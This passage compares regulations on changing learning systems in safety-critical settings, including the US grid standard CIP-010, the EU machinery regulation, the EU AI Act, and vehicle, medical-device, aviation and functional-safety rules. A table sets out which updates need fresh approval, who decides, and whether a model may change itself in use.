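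The mandatory standard CIP-010 requires operators of important parts of the American electricity grid to authorise and document changes to a recorded software configuration. At the most critical sites, they generally have to test a change before installing it. But because the standard concerns cybersecurity, an update that made a model forecast demand badly could pass every check.

The EU's new machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, explicitly covers machines that learn. A safety function may not change beyond the limits the manufacturer set in its risk assessment, even during the learning phase. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine, including by software, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected. A modification is substantial only if it creates a new hazard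 or increases a risk enough that the machine needs certain extra protective measures. An update that makes a robot 2% worse at recognising people might not qualify.

The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act and into this regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Binding law and guidance compared

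| Rules | Updates that need fresh approval or review | Who decides | May a model change itself in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding law** | | | |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and changes of purpose | Provider, with a notified body for many products | Yes, within limits assessed in advance |
| EU medical device regulation | Substantial changes, and for the highest-risk devices any change that could affect safety or performance | Manufacturer first, then the notified body | No ban, but notified bodies rarely accept it |
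| UN Regulation No. 156, where countries apply it | Updates that affect a type approval | Manufacturer first, then the approval authority | Not addressed |
| Chinese vehicle rules | Changes to approved parameters, and automated driving at level 3 or above; other updates need filing | MIIT | Not specifically addressed |
| Aviation rules on design changes | Major changes | EASA or the FAA | No established route to approval |
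| EU machinery regulation, from January 2027 | Substantial modifications | Whoever modifies the machine, with an outside body for learning safety components | Only within the manufacturer's limits |
| US chemical site rules | Any change except a like-for-like replacement | Employer | Not addressed |
| US grid standard CIP-010 | Changes to the recorded configuration | Operator | Not addressed |
| **Guidance and voluntary standards** | | | |
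| EASA concept paper and FAA roadmap | Retrained versions, through the aviation rules above | EASA or the FAA | Outside EASA's scope, and a later step for the FAA |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Changes that could affect a safety function | Manufacturer or operator | IEC 61508 advises against self-reconfiguration at levels 2 to 4 |
| Principles for AI in operational technology | No formal approval, but testing before live use | Operator | No specific rule, but people stay responsible for safety |
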